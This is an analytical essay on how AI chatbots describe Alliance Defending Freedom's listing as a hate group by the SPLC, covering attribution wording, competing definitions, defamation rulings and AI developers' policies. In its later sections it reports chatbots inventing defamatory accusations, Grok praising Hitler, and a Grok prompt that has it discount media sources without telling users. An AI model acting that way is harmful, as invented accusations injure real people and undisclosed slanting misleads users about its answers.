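In LLMpedia, a research project, language models write articles without looking anything up. Its entry on ADF, written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, calls ADF a "prominent American Christian legal advocacy organization" and doesn't mention the label until a section on criticism near the end. The entry attributes the label to the SPLC and adds that ADF "strongly rejects" it.

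However, the entry also says that the SPLC labeled ADF "for its positions on LGBTQ rights", which is ADF's explanation of the listing, not the SPLC's. The SPLC says that regarding homosexuality as unbiblical is not enough to list an organization, and that it looks for "known falsehoods" about LGBTQ people and repeated, groundless name-calling.

LLMpedia's entry by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, doesn't mention the SPLC or its label. It names the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Campaign as critics, and says that supporters compare ADF's work to that of other religious liberty groups. The entry is poor in other ways, and compares ADF's funding to that of "Alliance for Defending Freedom-style entities". Two articles can't show how either model usually behaves, but this one shows that an article can leave out the best-known criticism of an organization and still look balanced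 because it includes both critics and supporters.

### How attributed text can mislead

A label that comes first affects how people read what follows. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that some labels act like "shrieking sirens", making people deaf to finer distinctions. A writer could say "ADF, which the SPLC lists as a hate group, is a Christian legal organization that has won Supreme Court cases" or "ADF is a Christian legal organization that has won Supreme Court cases. The SPLC lists it as a hate group." Both versions contain the same facts and name the same source, but the first presents ADF as a hate group that also practices law.

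Where the label appears can also create slant across a set of answers. Wikipedia's introduction to Liberty Counsel, another Christian legal organization, gives the SPLC's classification right after describing the group's founding, much earlier than the introduction to ADF does. This may be unintentional, since different volunteers write different articles. A chatbot whose answers varied in the same way would treat similar organizations differently, even if it always attributed the label to its source.

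The verb used to attribute a label can also imply a judgment about it. Wikipedia's Manual of Style recommends "said", "wrote" and "according to", which are almost always neutral. "Noted", "found" and "pointed out" suggest that the speaker is right, while "claimed" and "asserted" suggest doubt. "Denied" can make the person replying sound guilty. Wikipedia's neutral point of view tutorial also says that writers can introduce their own bias even when they attribute a view.

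A model can name the source of a label and still favor one side through its choice of verbs. In "The SPLC noted that ADF is a hate group, which ADF denies," the word "noted" implies that the label is correct. In "The SPLC claims that ADF is a hate group, but ADF has explained that it defends religious freedom," "claims" casts doubt on the label and "explained" implies that ADF's account is true. Both sentences would pass a test that checked only whether the model named its source.

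The verb "designated" is a less obvious problem. Journalists, Wikipedia's editors and the SPLC's own supporters often write that the SPLC has designated a group. The US State Department uses the same verb when it puts a foreign group on its terrorist list, so a reader who doesn't know the SPLC could easily take it for a government agency. "Lists" is accurate and doesn't imply legal power.

Few people outside the United States will know what the SPLC is, so a good answer has to describe it, and that description can be slanted too. "The civil rights group that bankrupted the Klan", "a left-wing advocacy group" and "a nonprofit under federal indictment" are all defensible, but each would change how much weight a reader gives the label. A short description should identify the SPLC as a private advocacy group that tracks what it considers hate and extremism, since that is why it is relevant. The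 indictment should be mentioned in an answer mainly about the SPLC's credibility, but usually doesn't need to be in one about ADF. Bringing up the charges every time the SPLC is cited would amount to arguing against the label.

The choice of whom to quote can influence readers more than the choice of verb. If a model followed the SPLC's label for ADF with criticism from GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, readers would see a consensus. A reference book from ABC-CLIO reports that Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, told ADF that the SPLC uses the label "to intimidate groups like yours", which he said fight for religious freedom. If the model quoted him instead, readers would see an advocacy group at odds with the country's chief law enforcement officer. Both answers would use genuine, properly attributed quotations. The most informative people to quote are often those who break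 with their usual allies, such as Nadine Strossen, the former head of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has defended ADF.

The most common failure is probably not saying who applied the label, as in "ADF has been called a hate group". Wikipedia's Manual of Style lists "has been described as" as an example of "weasel words", which imply wide support without making clear who said what. It allows such phrases in an introduction if the article names the source later. A chatbot's answer is often only a paragraph long, with no later section in which to name the source.

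Even careful editors sometimes leave an accusation unattributed. For cases where the sources disagree, the essay on hate groups offers a model sentence in which the group "is often accused of homophobia" and "denies this". The sentence names no accuser and uses a verb that the style guideline warns about. The essay suggests quoting a prominent critic by name, but only as an option.

### Whether attribution is evasive

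One objection to attribution is that it lets a model repeat a damaging label without taking responsibility for it. Answering "the SPLC lists it as one" when someone asks whether ADF is a hate group tells them about the SPLC when they wanted to know about ADF. ADF's supporters can also object that attributing a smear still spreads it.

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) lists Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) as a hate group. Anyone can easily verify this, and ADF itself agrees that it is listed. Whether the label fits is a matter of judgment. By attributing the label to the SPLC, a model can state the listing as fact and leave that judgment open.

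Attribution is evasive when a model uses it for a claim that isn't in doubt. Saying that critics call the Klan racist, for example, creates false balance. Attributing the "hate group" label isn't evasive in the case of Alliance Defending Freedom, because whether the label fits isn't settled.

Stopping at the attribution is also evasive when the user has asked for more. If a user asks "What is ADF?", a model can answer completely by describing ADF's legal work and mentioning the SPLC's listing and ADF's reply. If the user asks "Is ADF a hate group?", the model should also explain what the SPLC's definition requires and which statements the SPLC relies on, with their dates. This takes perhaps three more sentences and helps the user reach a conclusion.

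If a user wants ADF described in ten words, there isn't room for the label, its source, the reason for it and ADF's reply, so the model should describe what ADF does and leave the label for a follow-up question. The same number of words about ADF's cases would tell the user more than a label without its source or reason. When there is room for the fuller answer, some users will read it and then ask whether the model thinks the label fits, and attribution doesn't answer that question.

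## Whether a model can decide for itself that an organization fits the label

Someone who has read that the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) lists Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) as a hate group may still want to know whether ADF is one. A model could assess this itself by stating a definition of "hate group", comparing ADF's words and actions with it, and saying whether ADF fits.

This approach is attractive because the answer depends on evidence instead of the watchdog's reputation. Neither the SPLC's indictment nor its victories over the Klan change what ADF wrote to the Supreme Court in 2003. The approach also treats organizations alike, at least in principle, because a model can apply one definition to ADF and to a far-left group that falls outside the SPLC's categories. Users who suspect bias can name a group from the other political side and ask the model to apply the same test.

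### ADF under two definitions

Suppose that a hate group is an organization that advocates violence against a class of people or wants to deny them equal legal rights. The Southern Poverty Law Center's main charges against Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) don't include advocating violence, so whether ADF fits this definition depends on whether it wants to deny a class of people equal legal rights.

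The best evidence that ADF fits the label is its brief in *Lawrence v. Texas*. The Texas law made it a crime for two men or two women to have kinds of sex that were legal for a man and a woman, so ADF was defending unequal treatment. The praise for India's ban in 2013 is weaker evidence, because the Indian law as written applied to heterosexual couples too. ADF can reply that it argued only that Texas was allowed to have such a law, and that the case is more than twenty years old. A model has to decide whether the definition covers an organization's past arguments or only its current ones.

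With ADF's recent work, the difficulty is deciding what "equal" means. In *303 Creative*, ADF said that its client would serve gay customers but wouldn't design a website celebrating a same-sex wedding, whoever ordered it. Critics reply that the people who order such websites are nearly always same-sex couples. The two sides mostly agree about what the designer wanted to do, so a model that calls it a denial of equal rights takes a side in an argument that divided the Supreme Court six to three.

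Now suppose that a group only has to malign people for an inborn trait, meaning say damaging and untrue things about them, to count as a hate group. The key evidence is the book in which Alan Sears, then ADF's president, and Craig Osten linked homosexual behavior to pedophilia. That claim is damaging, and research contradicts it. In *Are Children at Risk for Sexual Abuse by Homosexuals?*, Jenny, Roesler and Poyer (1994) reviewed the medical records of 352 children evaluated for suspected sexual abuse. They could identify an adult abuser in 269 cases, and two of those abusers were gay or lesbian.

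Even so, before applying the definition, a model would have to decide whether condemning behavior is different from condemning people. Sears and Osten wrote about behavior, and many Christian organizations insist on the difference. The Supreme Court declined to separate the two in a 2010 case about a Christian student group, but a reader can still think the difference matters. The model would also have to decide whether a book by an organization's president represents the organization's views, and for how long.

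If a definition says the targeted trait must be "inborn," a strict reading would exclude groups that malign immigrants or Muslims, because nobody is born an immigrant and people can change their religion. The SPLC avoids this by saying that hate groups "typically" attack people for immutable characteristics.

ADF's record in 2003 probably meets the second definition. Whether ADF meets it in 2026 depends largely on whether the organization should still be held responsible for a book by a president who left in 2017.

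### Choosing the definition

Whether Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) counts as a hate group depends more on the definition used than on most new facts about it. Judge Myron Thompson compared several definitions in *Coral Ridge Ministries Media v. Amazon.com* (2019), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. Under a 2015 FBI training manual, a hate group's "primary purpose" must be to stir up hostility and "malice" toward people of another race, religion, sexual orientation or similar group. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) requires only that a group's goals and activities rest "primarily or substantially" on a shared antipathy. Neither definition requires the group to be violent.

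ADF would probably not meet the FBI's definition. Bangert, its senior vice president, told Congress that ADF had won 18 Supreme Court cases since 2011 and serves thousands of churches, and much of that work has nothing to do with gay or transgender people. The question is closer under the ADL's definition because it includes the word "substantially." On the same evidence, an organization could therefore be a hate group under the SPLC's definition, a doubtful case under the ADL's, and not a hate group under the FBI's.

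A model can deal with this by answering conditionally. It could say that ADF isn't a hate group if the term requires advocating violence. It could add that ADF's past statements support the label if maligning gay people is enough, though its defenders dispute that those statements represent it today. This tells a reader more than "yes" or "no" and shows where someone could disagree.

Some users will still want a single answer. A model could begin with what most people picture when they hear "hate group", which is the Klan or neo-Nazis, as Sherman (2017) pointed out in *Is the Center for Immigration Studies a hate group*. It can fairly say that ADF is very different from those organizations, but it shouldn't present that contrast as settling the question, since a group can be unlike the Klan and still malign people.

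A model that judges ADF for itself could still rely on the SPLC's selection of evidence, because the SPLC's profile is the easiest place to find ADF's worst statements. Models' ratings of news sources also show political slant, which is a reason to doubt that they would weigh even a wider sample of ADF's publications impartially.

An AI company whose model routinely issued its own verdicts would in effect become a watchdog with far more readers than the SPLC. It would have no published file on each organization, and its verdicts might change with the wording of the question. These problems matter less in clear cases such as the Klan, which fits any reasonable definition of a hate group.

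### Fact, opinion and terms that are both

Calling an organization a "hate group" is partly a statement of fact and partly an opinion. Philosophers call terms that both describe and evaluate thick concepts. Bernard Williams made the idea well known in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), using examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. Calling an act brutal condemns it, but the speaker can also be mistaken, because whether the act was brutal depends on what happened. "Wrong" and "bad" are thin concepts because they condemn an act while giving hardly any idea of what it was.

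"Hate group" is thick in this sense because it both describes an organization's attitude to a class of people and condemns the organization for it. This explains why both sides in the argument over ADF feel that the facts are with them. The SPLC points to quotations that anyone can check, while ADF takes the label as an accusation of wickedness, which no quotation could prove.

Philosophers disagree about whether a term's description can be separated from its evaluation. R. M. Hare thought a speaker could state the description in neutral words and leave the evaluation out. If Hare is right, a model can report what ADF said about gay people and let readers decide whether to condemn it. John McDowell doubted that this always works, arguing that someone who didn't share or at least understand the evaluation might be unable to tell which new cases the term covers.

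The definitions of "hate group" partly support McDowell's side, because they explain "hate" with words such as "malign", "malice" and "antipathy", which are also evaluative or require a judgment about motive. A model can reduce the problem by checking narrower points, such as whether a statement was false and whether the speaker applied it to gay people in general, but someone still has to decide how many such statements make an organization a hate group.

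W. B. Gallie described a deeper kind of disagreement in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), over concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie's examples were art, democracy and social justice. People use such a concept to appraise something complex, and they can rank its parts differently. One person may judge a democracy mainly by whether voters can remove the government, and another by how equal its citizens are. People who disagree in this way accept some common model of what they are talking about, and each knows that others use the term differently.

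Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts fits "hate group" only in part. People do treat the Klan as the standard example, and they weigh violence, lies and political aims differently when they judge other organizations. But Gallie was describing achievements that rival groups claim for themselves, as political parties all claim to be democratic, and organizations don't compete to be called hate groups. He also hoped that rivalry would improve the thing in dispute, which makes little sense in this case.

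The paper is still useful because it separates real disputes from confusion. If ADF's critics take "hate group" to mean "maligns gay people" and its defenders take it to mean "advocates violence", they may be using the term differently rather than disagreeing about ADF, and a model can clear that up by stating both definitions. Any dispute that remains is real, such as whether condemning conduct maligns people. Gallie thought that argument couldn't end such disputes, but that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustained them. A model can therefore admit that the label is contested and still say that a particular argument is poor, such as the claim that the SPLC lists ADF only for believing in traditional marriage.

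### What the courts have decided

Several organizations have sued over the SPLC's labels, but the rulings mostly reflect how hard it is for a public figure to win a defamation case in the United States, not whether the labels fit. Under the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a well-known person or organization must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The statement must also be one that evidence can prove false.

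Coral Ridge Ministries Media, a Christian broadcaster in Florida, sued the SPLC after Amazon barred it from AmazonSmile for being on the Hate Map. It argued that a hate group is one that engages in or advocates crime or violence, and that it did neither. Judge Thompson noted that none of the four court opinions Coral Ridge cited defined the term, and that two never used it. The major dictionaries had no entry for it. Since "hate group" had no single accepted meaning, Thompson concluded that nobody could prove the label false. He compared the label to calling someone a "fellow traveler" of fascism, and contrasted it with accusing someone of a crime.

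Thompson limited this conclusion in a footnote. He wrote that the label might be provably false for an organization that fit no plausible meaning of it, such as a middle-school chess team with no views on anything except chess. Coral Ridge was not such an organization, because it describes homosexual conduct as "vile" and "shameful".

The appeals court agreed with the result but avoided Thompson's main argument. In *Coral Ridge Ministries Media v. Amazon.com*, Judge Wilson (2021) wrote that there is "a fair debate" about whether "hate group" can be defined precisely enough for the label to be proven false. The court ruled for the SPLC only because Coral Ridge had offered no facts suggesting that the SPLC doubted its own definition or its listing. When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He wanted to reconsider the actual malice rule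 and objected that the SPLC had lumped a Christian ministry with the Klan and neo-Nazis.

In 2019 the Center for Immigration Studies sued two SPLC leaders, Richard Cohen and Heidi Beirich, under a racketeering law written mainly for organized crime. It claimed that their blog posts calling it a hate group were wire fraud and had cost it more than $10,000 in donations. Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the suit, writing that the complaint showed only that the defendants had "advanced a conclusion that was debatable" (Kunzelman, *Lawsuit tossed over law center's hate group labels*).

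The appeal ruling is even less informative about the label. *Center for Immigration Studies v. Richard Cohen and Heidi Beirich* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2020) upheld the dismissal because one scheme against one victim isn't a "pattern" of racketeering. The court expressly took no view on whether the Center for Immigration Studies had described a fraud.

### The Dustin Inman Society

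D.A. King and the Dustin Inman Society, a Georgia group he founded to campaign against illegal immigration, brought the suit that came closest to testing a label. *The Estate of Donald A. King v. The Southern Poverty Law Center* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, contains an unusually detailed record of how the SPLC makes a listing.

For years the SPLC had listed the society as "nativist extremist", a lesser category. Beirich explained in 2011 that King was working through the political process rather than confronting immigrants. In October 2017 a newspaper reporter told the SPLC that the society was raising money through U.S. Inc., a foundation set up by John Tanton, whom the SPLC calls a white nationalist. An analyst then wrote a report recommending that the SPLC list the society as an anti-immigrant hate group. The analyst cited the Tanton connection,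 King's articles and social media posts, and his complaints to a state immigration board. Beirich approved the change that December and later called it a "totality-of-evidence situation".

The SPLC essentially used the definition-based method. It had a definition, gathered evidence and reached a conclusion. But much of the new evidence concerned whom the society associated with, and it is unclear from Beirich's phrase how much weight each item carried. A model that gave a similar overall impression would be just as hard to check.

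In *Donald A. King and Dustin Inman Society v. Southern Poverty Law Center* (2023), Judge Keith Watkins of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama let a case over the label "anti-immigrant" go ahead. The society argued that the label was false because the group opposed only illegal immigration. King's adopted sister and some members of the society's advisory board were immigrants. Watkins reasoned that evidence could prove the label true or false, and that the SPLC presents itself as an expert investigator rather than a pundit. If "immigrant" meant only someone lawfully in the country, as it does in federal law, the SPLC might have known that the label was wrong.

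That argument failed once the two sides had exchanged evidence. The society accepted that the SPLC uses "immigrant" in the dictionary sense, which includes people who enter illegally. King, who died before the ruling, had testified that once people call illegal border crossers immigrants, they can call groups like his anti-immigrant. In January 2026 Judge Corey Maze ruled for the SPLC. Most of the claims were too old. The remaining claim was about a 2021 listing, and the society didn't dispute that the SPLC official who approved the listing had believed what it said.

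Maze was unenthusiastic about this result. He described the society as complaining that the SPLC stretches common words to demonize its political opponents, and wrote that the society "may be right" and might even persuade a jury that the SPLC had defamed it under state law. But the First Amendment protects "perhaps even unfair" definitions if the speaker reasonably believes them. The estate and the society have appealed. Their lawyers argued in an 81-page brief in April 2026 that Maze had wrongly denied them access to evidence of actual malice, according to O'Neil (2026) in *Judge Blocked Conservatives From Discovery, Then Dismissed the Case*.

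### What a win for the SPLC proves

A ruling that a label is protected opinion shields the publisher from liability without establishing that the label is accurate. The SPLC could have won each of these cases even if it was wrong about the organization, because the courts decided them on the vagueness of the term, the SPLC's sincerity or the limits of racketeering law. A model that wrote "courts have upheld the SPLC's designation of Coral Ridge" would be misreporting what the courts decided.

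People also often make the opposite mistake of treating a label's subjectivity as evidence of corruption. Bangert did this when he told Congress that two federal courts had called the SPLC's designations "entirely subjective". He was citing the two 2019 decisions in favor of the SPLC. If "hate group" is too vague to prove false, that is a reason to be cautious about the label, but it doesn't show that the SPLC invented the evidence.

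A protected label can rest on facts that nobody disputes. The SPLC reported that Glen Allen, a lawyer for the city of Baltimore, had paid dues to the neo-Nazi National Alliance. The city fired him, and he sued. Courthouse News reports that Judge Catherine Blake found the SPLC's article and its Hate Map protected, and noted that Allen hadn't alleged that their factual statements were false.

The protection also belongs to private speakers, and a government that acts on the same list can be sued. In 2019 Michigan's attorney general and civil rights director announced new measures against hate as the SPLC released its annual list. The American Freedom Law Center, which was on the list, said the measures targeted it for its views. In *American Freedom Law Center v. Dana Nessel and Agustin Arbulu* (2020), Judge Paul Maloney denied the officials' request to dismiss the case.

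### The Nawaz settlement

The SPLC's best-known retraction, made without a court ruling, concerned Maajid Nawaz, whom it had included in its 2016 guide for journalists, *A Field Guide to Anti-Muslim Extremists*. Nawaz is a Muslim who left an Islamist movement and co-founded Quilliam, a British organization that opposed extremism. The guide's evidence included a cartoon of Muhammad that Nawaz had posted and a visit to a strip club, both weak reasons to call someone an anti-Muslim extremist.

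After Nawaz threatened to sue, the SPLC agreed in June 2018 to pay him and Quilliam $3.375 million, and Cohen, then the SPLC's president, apologized on video. The SPLC said that after more research it had found that Nawaz and Quilliam had made valuable contributions to public debate and condemned both anti-Muslim bigotry and Islamist extremism.

The settlement doesn't prove that the guide was defamatory, since organizations settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. The apology is more informative, because the SPLC admitted that it had changed its mind after further research. In 2015, it had also apologized to Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's first cabinet, and taken him off its list of extremists. Both cases concern individuals, and neither shows that the listing of ADF is wrong. But since watchdogs sometimes withdraw labels, a model should check whether a label has been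 withdrawn before repeating it.

### Whether attribution protects an AI company

Under the usual American rule, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is as responsible for it as the person who first made it, even when naming that person. Writing "a neighbor says Smith embezzled money" can be as legally risky as stating outright that Smith embezzled it.

One exception generally protects fair and accurate reports of official actions, which would cover a State Department terrorist listing but not the SPLC's map. Some courts also protect neutral reporting of serious charges that a prominent organization makes against a public figure. A federal appeals court did so in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), after The New York Times reported an Audubon Society official's charge that certain scientists were paid to lie. Other courts have rejected this second exception, and the Supreme Court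 has never adopted it.

Attributing the "hate group" label to the SPLC carries fairly little legal risk, because the SPLC does list ADF as one and courts have so far refused to hold the SPLC liable for the label itself. The bare statement "ADF is a hate group" is somewhat riskier. Both courts in the Coral Ridge case gave weight to the SPLC's published definition, and Judge Thompson wrote that he might have decided differently about actual malice without it. The developer of a chatbot that uses the label without a definition can't make that argument so easily. Giving the definition and the quotations also helps because American law protects opinions more when the speaker discloses the facts behind them.

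The law gives speakers less protection when they label small organizations. Thompson noted that the actual malice rule probably wouldn't apply if the SPLC had called an ordinary church a hate group, since most churches aren't public figures. A private organization usually has to prove only that the speaker was careless. A model is also likely to have the least information about local groups.

An AI company that reuses a watchdog group's list is making its own decision. Coral Ridge had accused Amazon of religious discrimination, and Judge Wilson rejected the claim because Amazon was expressing its own view when it used the SPLC's list to choose which charities to support. This reasoning protected Amazon but undercuts its explanation that it used the list to keep itself out of the decision.

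### Suits over what chatbots have said

False statements of fact are the greater danger for AI companies. A model might generate a false claim that a watchdog lists a group, or a made-up conviction to explain a listing. Lawsuits over chatbot output have mostly concerned errors of this kind.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist in 2023 that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun rights group. ChatGPT had made up the accusation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, quickly discovered the error and never published the accusation, so the judge found that a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and had suffered no damages.

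That reasoning may not help a company whose user believes the answer. It also comes from a state trial court, whose decisions don't bind other courts. And it would be odd for a company to rely on warnings that its product is unreliable while advertising it as a good way to find things out.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta in April 2025. Meta's chatbot had generated false claims that he took part in the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and he said these continued for months after he complained. That allegation matters because, after a specific complaint, a company can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the statement. The case settled in August 2025 with the legal questions unresolved, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

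Starbuck sued Google that October over false claims its models generated, including accusations of sexual assault. Google replied that made-up answers are a known problem with all language models, and that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading.

The case of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, looks more like an ordinary question about an organization. The company sued Google in 2025 because the AI summary at the top of search results included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says that customers canceled contracts after reading the summary. It also says that the pages Google linked to didn't support the claim, which would mean that citing sources didn't prevent the error. Wolf River won't have to prove actual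 malice if the court treats it as a private company. Neither of the suits against Google had reached trial by the end of 2025.

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing combined information about him with information about a man of nearly the same name who had pleaded guilty in a terrorism case. A judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, which produces no public precedent.

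These cases leave open whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for information that someone else provides, covers a chatbot's answers. It would probably protect a search result that shows the SPLC's own sentence. A company would have more trouble claiming that protection for a sentence its model composed, even one that paraphrases the SPLC, and the most trouble if the model reached its own verdict on ADF.

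## What developers and the US government ask of models

The large AI companies publish rules on how their models should handle politics, but none appears to have a rule for watchdog labels. Whether a chatbot calls Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) a hate group therefore depends partly on how it applies general instructions about loaded words, evidence and opinions. In 2025 a state attorney general and the White House began pressing AI companies over political bias in their models' answers.

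### The companies' rules

Companies set out many of these rules in long documents that they use in training. They put others in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before a conversation begins. System prompts are easier to change because editing them doesn't require retraining the model.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones where possible, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also wants Claude to be accurate and comprehensive, and to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic puts these principles in Claude's system prompt, but warns that this isn't foolproof.

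Anthropic also uses character training, which rewards Claude for answers that fit written descriptions of its character. In one description, Claude explains different views on subjects such as abortion and immigration without taking sides. In another, it answers so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people of all political views. It asks Claude to hold back its opinion mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, and the constitution explicitly rejects false balance. The system prompt that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 says that if a user demands a one-word answer about a contested issue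 or person, Claude may decline and explain why a longer answer is better.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Models should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Where there is no valid opposing perspective, they should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

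OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes the rules around five values, two of which are relevant to labels. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Some of the wording on objectivity may have changed, but the general approach probably has not. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

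OpenAI also published a paper in October 2025 that measures five kinds of political bias in models: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, refusing political questions without good reason, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and amplifying the slant of the question. A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, criticizes OpenAI for never defining what bias is. The list is still useful for judging how models handle labels. For example, if a user asks why the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) "smears" Christian groups, a model that adopts the word "smears" in its answer is amplifying the question's slant.

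xAI takes a different approach with its chatbot Grok, whose system prompts it has published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The prompt for Grok 4, from July 2025, tells the model to look for sources that represent all parties when a question involves subjective claims. It also tells Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and that it needn't mention this assumption to the user.

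Google and Meta have said less. Under Google's published approach, its Gemini app should present several viewpoints on divisive subjects in a balanced way unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. That is more a goal than a rule, and it doesn't cover what a model should do when the two sides disagree about what to call someone.

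Businesses that build products on these models can often change the rules. Anthropic doesn't require customers who use Claude through its programming interface to follow its principles on politics, as long as they obey its usage policy. A Christian broadcaster and a gay rights charity could therefore both build chatbots on Claude and give them opposite instructions about the SPLC's list. OpenAI also lets developers and users change the default viewpoint. But it says that in its own product, ChatGPT, third parties must not introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming an informed opinion.

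### "Is ADF a hate group?" under these rules

The companies haven't said how their rules apply to the question "Is ADF a hate group?", so the answers below are interpretations of those rules.

Claude and ChatGPT shouldn't leave out the SPLC's listing when someone asks this question. Anthropic wants comprehensive answers, and OpenAI treats concealing relevant facts as a way of steering the user. The rules are less clear on "What is ADF?", because a short description of any organization has to leave out most of what is known about it. Neither company says how prominent a watchdog's opinion must be before a model should include it.

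Of these companies' rules, OpenAI's rule on subjective terms comes closest to requiring attribution. "Hate group" is at least partly subjective, so ChatGPT shouldn't call ADF one in its own voice, but it can say that the SPLC lists ADF as one. However, the phrase "citing specific sources" could be read to allow a chatbot to write "ADF is a hate group" and follow it with a link to the SPLC's website, which many readers would never open.

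The examples in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec are inconsistent about saying who applied a label. One example answer calls the Islamic State (ISIS) "a designated terrorist organization" without saying who designated it, while another says the United States, the United Nations and the European Union did. The omission does little harm for ISIS, which nearly every government regards as a terrorist group, but the same wording about Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) would make a private group's label look official.

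Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec have answers that several principles would support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about an organization like ADF would be more instructive than one about ISIS, because the rules on evidence, loaded words and opposing views could lead to different answers.

Anthropic's preference for neutral terms also discourages Claude from calling ADF a hate group in its own voice, but it doesn't require Claude to name the SPLC. Claude could write that "some consider ADF a hate group, while others see it as a defender of religious freedom". That sentence gives two perspectives and takes no side, so it arguably satisfies the November 2025 principles. But it omits who made the judgment, which Wikipedia's guideline on weasel words warns against. The requirement to be comprehensive gives Claude a reason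 to say who made it, but a weaker one than an explicit rule about sources would.

The rules are least clear about whether a model should give its own verdict. OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions from the best evidence, and to answer moral questions by giving context without taking a stance. "Is ADF a hate group?" is both factual and moral, because the term describes an organization and condemns it. A model will look for a definition and try to apply it if it treats the question as factual, but will only describe the dispute if it treats the question as moral. The 2025 Spec doesn't specify which approach to use when a term is both.

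Anthropic's rule against unsolicited opinions doesn't settle the question either, because this user asked for an opinion. The constitution and the system prompt let Claude decline to give one, and a bare "yes" or "no" would fit both poorly. But they allow a conditional answer, which tells the user whether ADF meets different definitions without saying which definition to prefer.

The two companies also differ on how much space each side should get. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, while OpenAI wants the attention a view gets to be proportionate to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic's constitution rejects false balance, which rules out equal depth for the Ku Klux Klan. For ADF, Anthropic's approach suggests giving the SPLC's quotations and ADF's reply about the same space. OpenAI's approach requires an estimate of how widely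 people accept the label, and no good estimate exists. Scholars of extremism, federal judges, journalists and the public might all give different answers.

Grok's 2025 prompt most strongly favors the model reaching its own verdict on a label. It instructs Grok to analyze the sources itself and to distrust subjective views in the media, where readers most often encounter the SPLC's label. But the instruction names only the media, although ADF's press releases and the SPLC's profiles are just as subjective. Taken literally, it would lead Grok to discount a newspaper's description of ADF more than ADF's description of itself. Grok doesn't have to mention that it has discounted the newspaper, so the user may not know to correct for it.

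OpenAI's rules therefore fit the case for attribution best, and Anthropic's and Google's fit it somewhat less well. xAI's rules call for independent judgment and for some of the critics' distrust of established sources. Meta's stated goal is too general to compare with these positions. None of the five companies tells its models to repeat a watchdog's label as an expert finding, though the rules against false balance could justify doing so for the Ku Klux Klan.

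These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. Anthropic's published test of its principles, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, doesn't measure whether Claude names the source of a label. Instructions can also have unintended effects or change suddenly. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", xAI deleted an instruction for the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

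A later change to the Spec may help with loaded questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified on 18 August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This covers a question like "Why does the SPLC call Moms for Liberty a hate group?", because the SPLC doesn't call it one. "Why is ADF a hate group?" is harder because its premise is disputed rather than simply false. A model can answer it without accepting the premise by explaining why the SPLC applies the label.

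### Missouri's demand over a ranking of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots responded when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". In his office's release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey accused all four chatbots of giving misleading answers, though the release says only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last.

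Bailey argued under Missouri's consumer protection law that a company may be deceiving its customers if it advertises a neutral product and trains it to give biased answers. In his letters, he demanded all internal records on how the companies select or censor inputs, and an explanation of whether their algorithms treat political viewpoints differently. He also said the companies could lose the federal protection websites have from liability for content other people post.

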